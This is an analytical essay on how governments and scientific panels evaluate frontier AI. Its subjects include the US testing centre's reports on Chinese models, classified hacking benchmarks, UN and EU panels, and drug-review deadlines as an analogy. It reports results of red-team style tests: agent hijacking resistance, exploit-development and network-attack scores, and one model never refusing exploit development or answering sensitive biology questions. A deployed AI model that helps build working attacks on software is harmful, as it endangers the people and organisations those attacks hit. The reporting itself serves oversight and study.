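The centre appears to have tried to be fair to GLM-5.2. For the mathematics tests it used a prompt from the model's developer, Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly. It also reported findings that someone who only wanted to discredit a Chinese product would have left out: GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, publicly known attacks never hijacked it when it worked as an agent, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests.

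Britain's AI Security Institute provides a partial check on the American centre's results. The American centre estimated GLM-5.2's lag in hacking at four months, and the British institute estimated it at four to seven. The two bodies work together, and the American centre runs some of its tests on the British institute's software, so a shared error could affect both results. But they answer to different governments, so their similar estimates make it less likely that Washington ordered a result.

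Z.ai had claimed that its model's ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On the centre's own software test, the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. The centre has a sound reason for keeping this test private, which is to stop companies from training their models on the questions, but this also prevents Z.ai from repeating the test and contesting the score.

The comparison of safeguards deserves more criticism because the centre tested the models under different conditions. It used the American models through online services, with the filters that ordinary customers encounter. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any extra filters that Z.ai might apply to its own service. It found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did, and never refused to help develop working attacks on software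 in ten test tasks. A business planning to run GLM-5.2 itself needs this comparison, but it is a lopsided measure of how carefully the two countries' companies protect the public. CAISI disclosed the setup in an appendix and warned that tests through the companies' own services might give different results.

The appendix shows that the centre took care over its methods, but somebody edited at least one line of the report after the testing ended. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) has a cover date of 8 July, when the centre completed the assessment, yet it gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, the day the report came out. Updating that figure is harmless, but readers cannot tell whether anybody changed anything else.

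The choice of what to test served policy more clearly than the method did. One example is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the British institute of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, published a week after the model's release. In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the American models took full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

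The testers' main finding was that Kimi K3 performs "significantly below" the leading models. Lutnick correctly posted that the report showed the United States still ahead. But the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards for this comparison, so the results also show that the most dangerous hacking models in the study were American. The official summary presented the result as a Chinese shortfall, though someone responsible for protecting hospitals from cyberattack might have thought the danger of the American models more important.

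The centre's focus on Chinese models also has an innocent explanation. Anyone can download a Chinese model with open weights, test it and publish the results, but the centre needs an American company's agreement to test an unreleased model, and the company will want some of the findings kept private. The centre's official duties also include assessing adversaries' systems. Republican Senator Ted Budd has defended this work, saying it helps American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. His defence would be stronger if the centre published equally detailed reports on American models. Without them, most of its individual comparisons can be trustworthy and still give readers a one-sided picture.

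### The case for secrecy

On 2 June 2026, a week before the reported ban, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. Budd (2026) set out its main provisions in a letter to the White House. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency must develop "a classified benchmarking process" to measure how well advanced models can hack. They also decide how capable a model must be to fall under the process. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers, so even the company that built a model may need the NSA's permission to see what the government found.

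None of those officials runs NIST, and the centre's duties now cover only unclassified evaluations. The order can reduce the centre's importance without abolishing it, because it gives other agencies the job of measuring how well advanced models can hack and makes that process classified.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, CBS News reported. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was still resisting disclosure. Secrecy is easier to justify for particular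 test results than for the rules of testing. Without the rules, outsiders cannot judge whether the government treats companies alike or follows its own procedure.

The security argument for classifying results is serious. The British institute hides its methods because criminals could copy them and developers could game the tests, and both reasons apply here. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a separate NIST programme that also grades models on data withheld from the public. A foreign intelligence service could also use a detailed report on a model's hacking skill to judge whether the model is worth stealing. The NSA knows things about real attacks that it could never put in a public test, so a classified process may produce better science as well as safer science.

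These security concerns justify hiding methods and unrepaired weaknesses more than they justify hiding overall scores. The July 2026 evaluations further weaken the case for hiding scores. In its GLM-5.2 report, the centre published the hacking scores of American models. On a test of building working attacks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent, against 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. If such scores were too dangerous to release, officials should have removed them. A full report on Mythos might have contained far more sensitive material, but security alone does not explain why American scores could appear in a report about a Chinese model.

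On 26 June, Budd asked the administration to let the centre publish again "to the extent possible". He did not oppose the NSA's role, and praised its expertise. He argued that open findings help researchers and companies improve their own work, and that the centre had earned the trust of the leading AI companies. Budd belongs to the president's party, so his request is hard to dismiss as partisan. But his examples were the DeepSeek evaluations, the part of the centre's work least likely to embarrass the administration. ABC News reported that by August members of Congress were asking why the reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped.

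### The Anthropic decision

According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June, ten days after the executive order, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and let them return on 1 July. The dispute tested the centre's influence, because the centre is part of the department and exists to evaluate models of this kind.

The centre's findings seem to have had little influence. According to Transformer, Fall received a briefing on the model's capabilities, and his staff appear to have tested it themselves days before it went offline. But the decision resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president, including the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the investor and former White House AI adviser David Sacks, and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with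 Anthropic and officials the following week, but it was Bessent and Wiles who then pressed Commerce to restore access.

This account depends partly on unnamed sources and on *Politico*'s reporting about who took part in the discussions. It cannot show what the officials had read before they met. They may also have decided for reasons that no test of the model could settle, such as distrust of the company. Still, if a government can withdraw two of the world's most capable models while its own testers have little part in the discussion, more freedom for the testers would not by itself have changed much, because nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to them.

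Transformer pointed to another sign of weakness in the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. The documents list several flaws found by the British institute but none found by the American centre. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies choose what to include and the centre may have reported flaws in confidence. Still, the omission means the centre gets little public credit for its testing, which makes it easier for officials to ignore.

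### Money

ABC News reported that the centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute receives. Transformer put the budget higher, at about $15 million for 2026, and British funding at almost six times that amount.

The two accounts of the centre's funding agree once a loan is included. Congress provides $10 million a year, and the centre also has a $10 million loan over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The loan adds $5 million a year, for an annual total of $15 million. The comparisons with Britain also match, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and "almost six times" $15 million is slightly less than $90 million.

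The lower figure matters more for the centre's independence. The loan covers only two years, so a third of the 2026 budget is temporary, and the permanent part is small enough that an administration could underfund it without attracting much notice. A bill in Congress would authorise $20 million and establish the centre in law. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This backing is useful, but it comes from a company whose models the centre tests.

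Funding gives the centre some protection against industry influence because it helps the centre keep skilled staff. The centre still employs highly regarded researchers, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, but AI companies can pay them far more than the government can. If the centre could not keep them, it would have to rely more on what the companies tell it about their own models, even if officials never interfered with its findings.

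### The science council's report

On 4 October Trump turned to a different group for an assessment of AI risk, announcing the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

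At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a committee of advisers whom the president appoints. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, listed the three subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
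- control of AI models and accountability for them

The task force adopted its charter the same day, which started a 120-day period for its work. Counted from that meeting, the period ends on 12 February 2027. This gives the council less than four months to cover three subjects, any of which could take a scientific committee a year.

The list is fairly broad, and its third subject is a central concern for many AI researchers. But the task force controls the agenda, and the president chooses the experts. The experts' private interests also matter, especially on accountability, because any adviser with a stake in an AI company would be helping to decide what that company should be held accountable for. The task force also plans to consult the developers of the most advanced models. It has little choice, since they hold much of the evidence, but they will be describing risks that could lead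 to restrictions on their own products.

When the Associated Press asked about the testing centre in November, the White House replied with a statement about the task force and a PCAST report that Trump had already commissioned. It gave no findings from the report. The White House also said Trump would ensure "continued U.S. leadership" in the technology, which is a policy goal rather than a scientific question.

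The council cannot replace the centre because it has no laboratory and cannot test models itself. It will need results from the centre, the intelligence agencies or the companies. If the centre does not publish its evaluations of American models, readers of the council's report will not be able to check its conclusions against the government's tests.

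## Who controls the scientific panels on AI?

The experts on the three main scientific panels on AI decide the content of their findings. Governments influence the panels by nominating or appointing people, holding the meetings that set the deadlines for reports, and supplying money and staff. The International AI Safety Report relies heavily on one chair and on the British government. The UN General Assembly as a whole created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but the panel had to produce its first report while it was still working out its own procedures. The European Union's panel has the clearest rules and works most closely with a regulator.

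| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the people | A chair leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names and the General Assembly appoints them | The European Commission |
| Setting the questions | The chair and writers, within a remit from the 2023 summit | The panel, but military AI is off limits | The AI Act, though the panel can raise an alarm unprompted |
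| Setting the date | The calendar of AI summits | A yearly meeting of governments | No fixed date for alerts |
| Changing the text | The chair and writers, after review | The 40 members | The panel |
| Paying | Britain and a Canadian institute supply the secretariat | Voluntary donors, plus existing UN staff | The EU, with possible fees from member states |
| Declaring interests | The report prints contributors' affiliations | Members must disclose, but no rule requires publication | Members must publish a declaration |

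### One chair and a hundred advisers

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, became chair of the International AI Safety Report in November 2023, after the Bletchley Park summit. Bengio wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the climate panel, the IPCC, inspired the report. But the report does not use the IPCC's line-by-line approval, in which governments and scientists agree on each sentence of a summary.

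For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divided the work between people who write and people who comment. The writing team has more than 30 members, including two lead writers and the heads of the chapters. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to three groups: an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate". Government nominees and reviewers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can therefore argue for changes but cannot insist on them.

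The chair has ultimate responsibility for the result. This makes it easier to settle arguments before a deadline, but it means that readers are trusting one man's judgement to an unusual degree. He is a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, and critics of the UN panel, which he co-chairs, have complained about that.

Britain's influence is mostly administrative. Of the fourteen people named in the secretariat, nine work for the AI Security Institute and five for Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the copyright. None of this gives a minister the right to edit a chapter, but the report would be hard to produce without the secretariat.

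The 2026 edition also covers less than the first. It concentrates on risks from the most capable models and leaves out bias, environmental harm, privacy and copyright. Bengio attributed the narrower scope to a long consultation and a wish to complement the UN panel's work. That division of labour is reasonable, although the UN panel had no members until the month the report came out. A year earlier, British ministers had removed bias from the AI Security Institute's remit. There is no evidence that they wanted it left out of the report too, but an outsider would find it very hard to tell if they had.

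The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, home to most of the companies whose models the report covers.

### Updates between editions

The report's publication schedule follows the summits. The UK government published the first full edition in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France, and the second appeared in February 2026, in time for one in India. Because a yearly report on AI can be out of date well before the next one arrives, Bengio's team also published two short Key Updates in 2025, one in October on the newest models' capabilities and the resulting risks, and one in November on safeguards.

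A short update is quicker to produce than a full report because it can cover only the subject that has changed. Officials get the news months earlier, and the next full edition can correct any errors in the update.

The UN panel can do something similar by issuing thematic briefs between its annual reports. It has named AI and the environment, child safety, and the effectiveness of governance measures as likely subjects. Oweke points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Less scrutiny may be acceptable for a narrow factual question, such as how well a new model performs on a test, but it is riskier for a subject like child safety, where there are few studies and people already disagree about what they mean.

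### The European Union's panel

The EU's panel of independent experts comes from the AI Act, the union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models, and does not write a general survey of the science. If the experts suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that sets out the facts. The Commission may then demand documents from the company or have the model evaluated.

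The experts can also ask the Commission to demand information they need for their own work. Britain's AI Security Institute cannot call on such a power and depends on voluntary access.

The EU AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of every company that provides AI systems, to take instructions from no one, and to make their declarations of interests public. A researcher employed by Google DeepMind can sit on the UN panel but not on the EU's. This strictness keeps the people who know the newest models best off the EU's panel.

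The arrangement also has weaknesses. The Commission picks the experts who will warn it, and it does not have to act on their alerts. The act does not require anyone to publish the alerts, so a warning that the Commission ignored might never become public.

### How far should governments guide the UN panel?

Governments disagreed about who should control the UN panel before it existed. The developing countries, for which Oweke negotiated, wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. They also wanted a bigger role in nominating its experts. The richer countries fiercely opposed any link that might let governments influence the panel.

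The developing countries had a good reason for their position. Most of them cannot build or inspect an advanced model, and even a panel fully independent of ministers could spend its time on the concerns of a few wealthy universities and companies. A formal link would have given developing countries some assurance that the panel would study their problems. But every government could use such a link, including those that want to protect an AI industry or avoid discussion of how they use AI on their own citizens.

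The negotiators left much of the question unanswered. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the number of members and their three-year term. It requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and limits the panel to one annual report plus any briefs the panel thinks necessary. It does not specify how members settle disagreements, who approves drafts, or what happens after someone discloses a conflict of interest. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on fuller principles and adopted a vague text because it was politically convenient.

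At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all the member governments decides the procedures, and a small elected bureau applies them. The AI panel has no plenary, so its two co-chairs, with up to three vice-chairs, have to make the rules as well as apply them. This gives them great freedom, but it also means that they write the rules that are supposed to restrain them.

Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN itself. UN agencies compete for donors and responsibility over AI, and Oweke says that member states did not want to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, preferring to draw staff from across the UN. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with some staff from other agencies. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel says that the secretariat does not direct the science and that findings do not need UN approval.

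That assurance is more believable because the three people who helped edit and draft the first report came from the United Nations University, and answered to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. However, they still had to keep to the secretariat's timelines.

Member states kept more influence over the panel than one might expect from the argument over a formal link. The Secretary-General gave "due consideration" to governments' nominees when choosing 40 candidates from more than 2,600 applications, and the General Assembly appointed those 40. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* describes what some delegations said on that occasion. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own expertise) as a core issue, and Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest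 involving an expert nominated by Russia.

The Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms at a review in its 2027–28 session. The panel's first full annual report is due in May 2027, months before that session opens, so members will be finishing the report as the governments that read it prepare to consider the panel's future.

The panel has also invited requests from governments. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised to take account of what governments discussed at their July meeting, and said it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This gives governments some of the control over the panel's agenda that the richer countries had tried to keep from them. It may be sensible, since a panel that ignores its readers' questions will lose those readers. But the panel did not explain how it would choose between requests,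 or on what grounds it could refuse one.

The panel was already receiving requests on 19 June, when its co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, briefed the General Assembly. According to UN Transcripts' automatic record, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the EU suggested nine subjects for briefs. The main group of developing countries asked whether the report would contain concrete recommendations. India wanted the panel to give the benefits of AI as much attention as its dangers, and told it to keep strictly to its mandate.

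Bengio answered that the panel makes no recommendations because doing so would soon politicise it. Ressa distinguished interest, which she called healthy, from interference. No delegation asked for a particular finding, at least in public, and their requests look normal for a body that works for governments.

### Four months to a first report

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, and they first met on 3 March. The governments' meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, was scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. The panel released its report on 1 July, 120 days after its first meeting.

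The members spent much of that time getting organised, as most of them had never worked together. They formed seven working groups on subjects from the science of AI to child safety. In April they met for three days in Madrid, where they agreed on a structure and set up a small group of volunteers to make urgent editorial decisions. They also held more than 60 online meetings. At the launch, in another recording on UN Transcripts, Ressa said that the writing itself took about a month and a half and that the figures ran only through May.

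The panel coped by delivering less than the UN had announced. In its FAQ, the UN had promised an "inaugural annual report" for July, but the panel produced a preliminary report, which the United Nations (2026) described as initial work ahead of a "first comprehensive report in 2027". The panel is therefore reporting in stages, with quick, limited findings first and fuller ones when more evidence is in. Calling the report preliminary was more honest than presenting six weeks of writing as a finished assessment.

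The panel could not yet draw confident conclusions about whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how it will affect jobs, how much it increases the risk of an engineered pandemic, or whether existing AI rules work. These gaps exist mainly because the research is limited, and another year may not fill them.

The UN panel also left wider consultation with outside experts for later. Bengio told the Assembly that it might set up a way to do this. Drafts of the International AI Safety Report, by contrast, go through several groups of outside reviewers. The UN panel had 40 authors who could check one another's work, which is a real safeguard, but they were all working to the same deadline.

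Governments had five days to read the panel's report before they met. At the launch, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave them his own conclusion from it, "do not wait". Out of respect for the panel's independence, he then left the co-chairs to take questions. A reporter asked why the panel had not called for an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role. Recommendations are harder to avoid in a speech than in a report. In June, Ressa had told the Assembly that there was time to act and that the panel was asking governments to do so.

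### The critics' case

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism so far. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the panel had asserted its independence without demonstrating it. They did not oppose the idea of a panel, and Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed it. They also stressed that they had no evidence of capture, meaning control of the panel by the interests it assesses.

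#### Money

The panel named its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology wealth. It did not publish the amounts, the conditions, or the split between money and in-kind support, so readers cannot tell whether losing one donor would stop the work or only inconvenience it. Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work.

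The problem began with the resolution, which gave the panel no dedicated budget. It provided for UN staff support "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, as long as these were public. As a result, when Bengio reported to the General Assembly on AI in June, he also asked it for money. He told the delegates how useful the Madrid meeting had been and asked them to keep funding such gatherings. The richer countries had refused to give governments a formal channel of influence, yet all three government donors are rich countries.

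Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) defends the arrangement. It argues that rich countries should pay more because they have most of the money, data and computing power, provided that their support brings shared capacity, transparent governance and shared ownership as well as their own agendas. This is reasonable, but outsiders can't check whether the support meets those conditions without knowing the amounts given and the terms attached.

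#### Members' interests

Oweke counted four members of the UN's AI panel whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. They include a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at Microsoft, according to AFP's *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* (2026). Membership appears to be unpaid, according to a UN official cited by Citizen Portal, which is not a strong source. If so, members depend on their employers for income while they assess AI, and these four work for companies that sell it.

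There are arguments for including people who work at AI companies. Their four votes out of forty cannot decide a conclusion, and they know things that academics do not. The resolution also requires every member to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, both as a candidate and throughout their service. Each member has promised, as a UN expert, not to take instructions from any government or other source.

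However, the resolution requires donations to be published, but not members' interests. Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the report. They want full public declarations, a standing committee to examine them, and rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion. The EU had asked about this in June, and Ressa listed the panel's safeguards: continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who could enter meetings or see documents. These should help keep companies and embassies out of meetings, but they do much less to address the interests of people entitled to attend.

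#### Disagreement

The panel's task includes recording where scientists disagree. Tucker and colleagues complained that it had played down these disagreements by presenting a "broad consensus" while noting that members did not necessarily endorse every point. They asked it to define consensus, set out competing views, and state how confident it was in its findings.

The co-chairs' account partly supports them. Ressa told the Assembly that forty people who must agree "build toward the center", and that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That is useful to a minister who wants to know the least that the experts could agree on, but one preparing for the worst plausible outcome needs to know what the more worried members believed and how many of them there were. The report leaves this out, along with the same information about members who were less worried than its text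 suggests.

Before publication, each member of the panel could read the whole report and either sign off or have an objection stated at the end. No single member could veto the text. Bengio said that nobody used the right to object, because the members had negotiated their differences beforehand.

This protected the report from one determined opponent, who might have been acting for a government. But it is weak evidence that the members agreed. A member with doubts about three sentences would hesitate to put a formal objection at the back of a document that 39 colleagues had just finished. A confidence rating beside each main finding would let members show smaller doubts at much less personal risk.

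#### Whose evidence?

The panel warned that AI developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues replied that the panel's own claims about AI capabilities rely on evidence from developers and groups close to them, and that the panel never explained how it corrected for that reliance.

One of their examples is not very convincing. They object to an estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling, but that estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests models and does not sell them.

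*Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, traced the sources for the report's box on Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking ability. It found two pages by Anthropic and a post from Mozilla, which had used the model to find flaws in its Firefox browser. The blog overstates its case by saying the sources stop at 7 April, since the Mozilla post dates from May. But better evidence was available by the end of April, when Britain's AI Security Institute had published the result of its own tests, which also found Mythos exceptionally capable. The panel's claim was probably right, but the panel could have based it on the institute's tests rather than on sources with a commercial interest.

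The panel also draws on the International AI Safety Report, which it cites at least twice. Bengio leads both the panel and the safety report, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report. When the two reports agree, a minister should not count them as two entirely separate opinions.

#### Priorities

Tucker and colleagues asked why the most advanced models and catastrophic risks featured so prominently, while the everyday harms of existing systems got less attention. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the best-known members. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* is harsher. It argues that warnings about terrifyingly powerful AI serve as free advertising for the industry and draw attention away from the people who build and direct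 the systems.

The report is broader than this suggests, covering health, education, farming, work, children's rights and the many languages that AI serves badly. The co-chairs are also not alone in their concern about catastrophic risk, since governments have held summits about it. The complaint about method is harder to answer because, although the members chose the seven themes together, the panel did not publish its reasons for putting some findings in the executive summary and others later in the report.

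### Has the panel responded?

The panel does not appear to have published a reply to Tucker and colleagues or a set of procedures like the one they proposed. The co-chairs' remarks to the General Assembly in June, before the criticism appeared, are the closest thing to an answer. The sign-off procedure Bengio described addresses part of the complaint about disagreement, and Ressa's safeguards address part of the complaint about interests. Both explanations came in a speech, which is less useful to outsiders than a written rule the panel could be held to.

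In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after his publication found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not prove that anyone changed a finding. If the panel published each member's declaration of interests and a list of who drafted each part of the report, readers could see whether a member with such a tie had written about the company concerned.

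## What does a deadline do to a scientific judgement?

The UN panel wrote its first report in 120 days, and nobody can tell how another six months would have changed it. Drug approval offers better evidence because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged hundreds of new drugs against fixed deadlines, and its mistakes often come to light later, when patients suffer harm and the drug gets a new warning or leaves the market. Drugs approved just before a deadline seem to have had more of these problems than other drugs, although FDA officials dispute the finding and the size of the effect is uncertain.

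### The review clock

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies would pay fees that the agency would use to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to time limits that began when a company submitted its application. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments or treat a disease that has none. For other drugs it was twelve months, which Congress cut to ten in 1997. The agency had to review nine in ten drugs on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in funding for staff.

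Average FDA drug review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Some of that drop must have come from the extra reviewers rather than the deadline.

The deadline also changed when the FDA approved drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used data on 1,034 drugs approved since 1950 to estimate, for each month of review, the chance that the agency would approve a drug it was still reviewing. For priority drugs under the six-month limit, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before the 1992 law.

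### Drugs approved just before the deadline

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) first reported that these last-minute approvals had more safety problems later. The 2012 study covered a longer period. For the main comparison, Carpenter and colleagues divided 337 new drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 into those approved in the last two months before their deadline and all the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the company's experience and how many drugs for the same disease the FDA had already approved.

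Drugs approved at the last minute had 3.27 times the odds of other drugs of later needing a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. If 5 in 100 other drugs needed such a warning, about 15 in 100 last-minute ones would. The odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high, but this estimate is very imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn. The published standard error implies a 95 per cent range from about 1.5 to 32.

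Rushed work at the end of a review could explain the pattern. That is when the agency settles the label, including the doses and warnings that doctors rely on. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications and consult outside advisers. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to have gone before an advisory committee, but they had only weak evidence that this was especially true of last-minute approvals. If labels are the problem, many of the drugs may have deserved approval but needed better instructions.

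The study includes only drugs that the FDA approved. It therefore cannot show whether deadlines also led reviewers to turn down good drugs.

### The agency's objections

According to KFF Health News, the FDA first replied that the deadlines were guidelines and that managers were allowed to miss them. Carpenter and colleagues note that the agency began to apply the deadlines less strictly in March and April 2008, around the time the first study came out.

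Agency officials also challenged the data. One of them, Clark Nardinelli, later wrote a comment on the 2012 study, *Time Enough for Safety*, with Schick and Lanthier. The three said that the study's data set contained several clear errors and that its analysis left out obvious confounding variables, meaning other differences between the drugs that could explain the result. When they corrected the data and added such variables, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

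The 2012 article had already addressed part of this criticism. It repeated the analysis with 342 drugs, tried different time windows, and matched last-minute approvals with similar drugs approved at other times. None of these checks produced a significant result in the opposite direction. But the article acknowledged that the estimates varied with the method and that matching cannot remove unmeasured differences.

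The most obvious such difference is how difficult the drugs were to review. A drug with worrying trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline, and it might have caused problems however long the review took. This probably explains some of the pattern, but it is less convincing as a full explanation, because the comparison group included drugs that had overrun their deadlines, and many of those should have been difficult to review too.

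Newer studies also disagree. RAPS, a professional society for people in drug regulation, described a study by FDA officials of more than 200 drugs submitted from late 1997 and launched before 2010. How close a drug came to its deadline did not help predict a withdrawal or a boxed warning. But only 11 drugs were withdrawn and 30 received warnings, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

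Nicholas Downing and colleagues counted more kinds of problem, including the FDA's safety announcements. According to the abstract reproduced in PCOM Library's *Hot Topics*, they found 123 safety events affecting 71 drugs over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. Drugs approved near their deadline had 1.9 times the rate of such events, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05. This estimate is the more precise one and comes from a different team. Together, the studies make a moderate effect more likely than none, but they do not support a sevenfold one.

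### December

Regulators also rush when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15 per cent of approvals in the United States and 21 per cent in the other countries, compared with about 8 per cent if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.

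Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. The American estimate is only marginally significant with controls for disease and year together, while the European one is firmer. The December drugs had even more reports in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in that month.

Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications for a December decision. This helps address the concern that more difficult drugs explain the pattern. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators want to finish pending work before a break. They say the haste produces approvals rather than rejections because everybody can count approvals at the end of the year, while the harm from a bad one may take years to appear.

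Popular drugs get more reports because more people take them. The authors adjusted for this in the American data, but a report still shows only that somebody suspected the drug.

### Speed without a last-minute rush

Regulators can speed up a drug's approval without rushing their scientific judgement. Since 2012 the FDA has offered a "breakthrough" designation to drugs for serious conditions whose early results look much better than existing treatments. Senior regulators then advise the company throughout development, including on the design of its trials. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), a think tank's summary of a study in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, reports that the designation cut late-stage development time by 23 per cent, and that the drugs were as safe after approval as similar ones that had taken the ordinary route. The time was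 saved before the final review, so the reviewers did not have to hurry their own work.

A more recent programme shortened the final review itself. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, introduced vouchers for products that served five national priorities, and the agency aimed to review those products in one to two months. Peter Stein, who used to run the agency's Office of New Drugs, said the timetable was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

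The FDA awarded 22 vouchers, none of them after Makary left in May 2026. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported in November that the agency had quietly shelved the programme. According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), the health department insisted that the pilot was continuing. It is too early to judge the drugs' safety. In Downing's study, the median time from approval to a first safety event, among drugs that had one, was 4.2 years.

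### What a short test can rule out

AI testing has no comparable record of decisions and later harm, but a simple calculation shows one risk of a short test. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2 per cent of runs. Each run then has a 0.98 chance of being harmless, so a tester who does 50 independent runs has a 36 per cent chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of seeing nothing wrong.

A tester who has seen no failures will want to know how high the true failure rate could still be. The usual answer is the 95 per cent upper limit, which is the failure rate at which the same number of runs would produce no failures only 5 per cent of the time. For n runs without a failure, it is roughly 3 divided by n.

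| Runs | Chance of missing a 2% danger | Upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | about 15% |
| 50 | 36% | about 6% |
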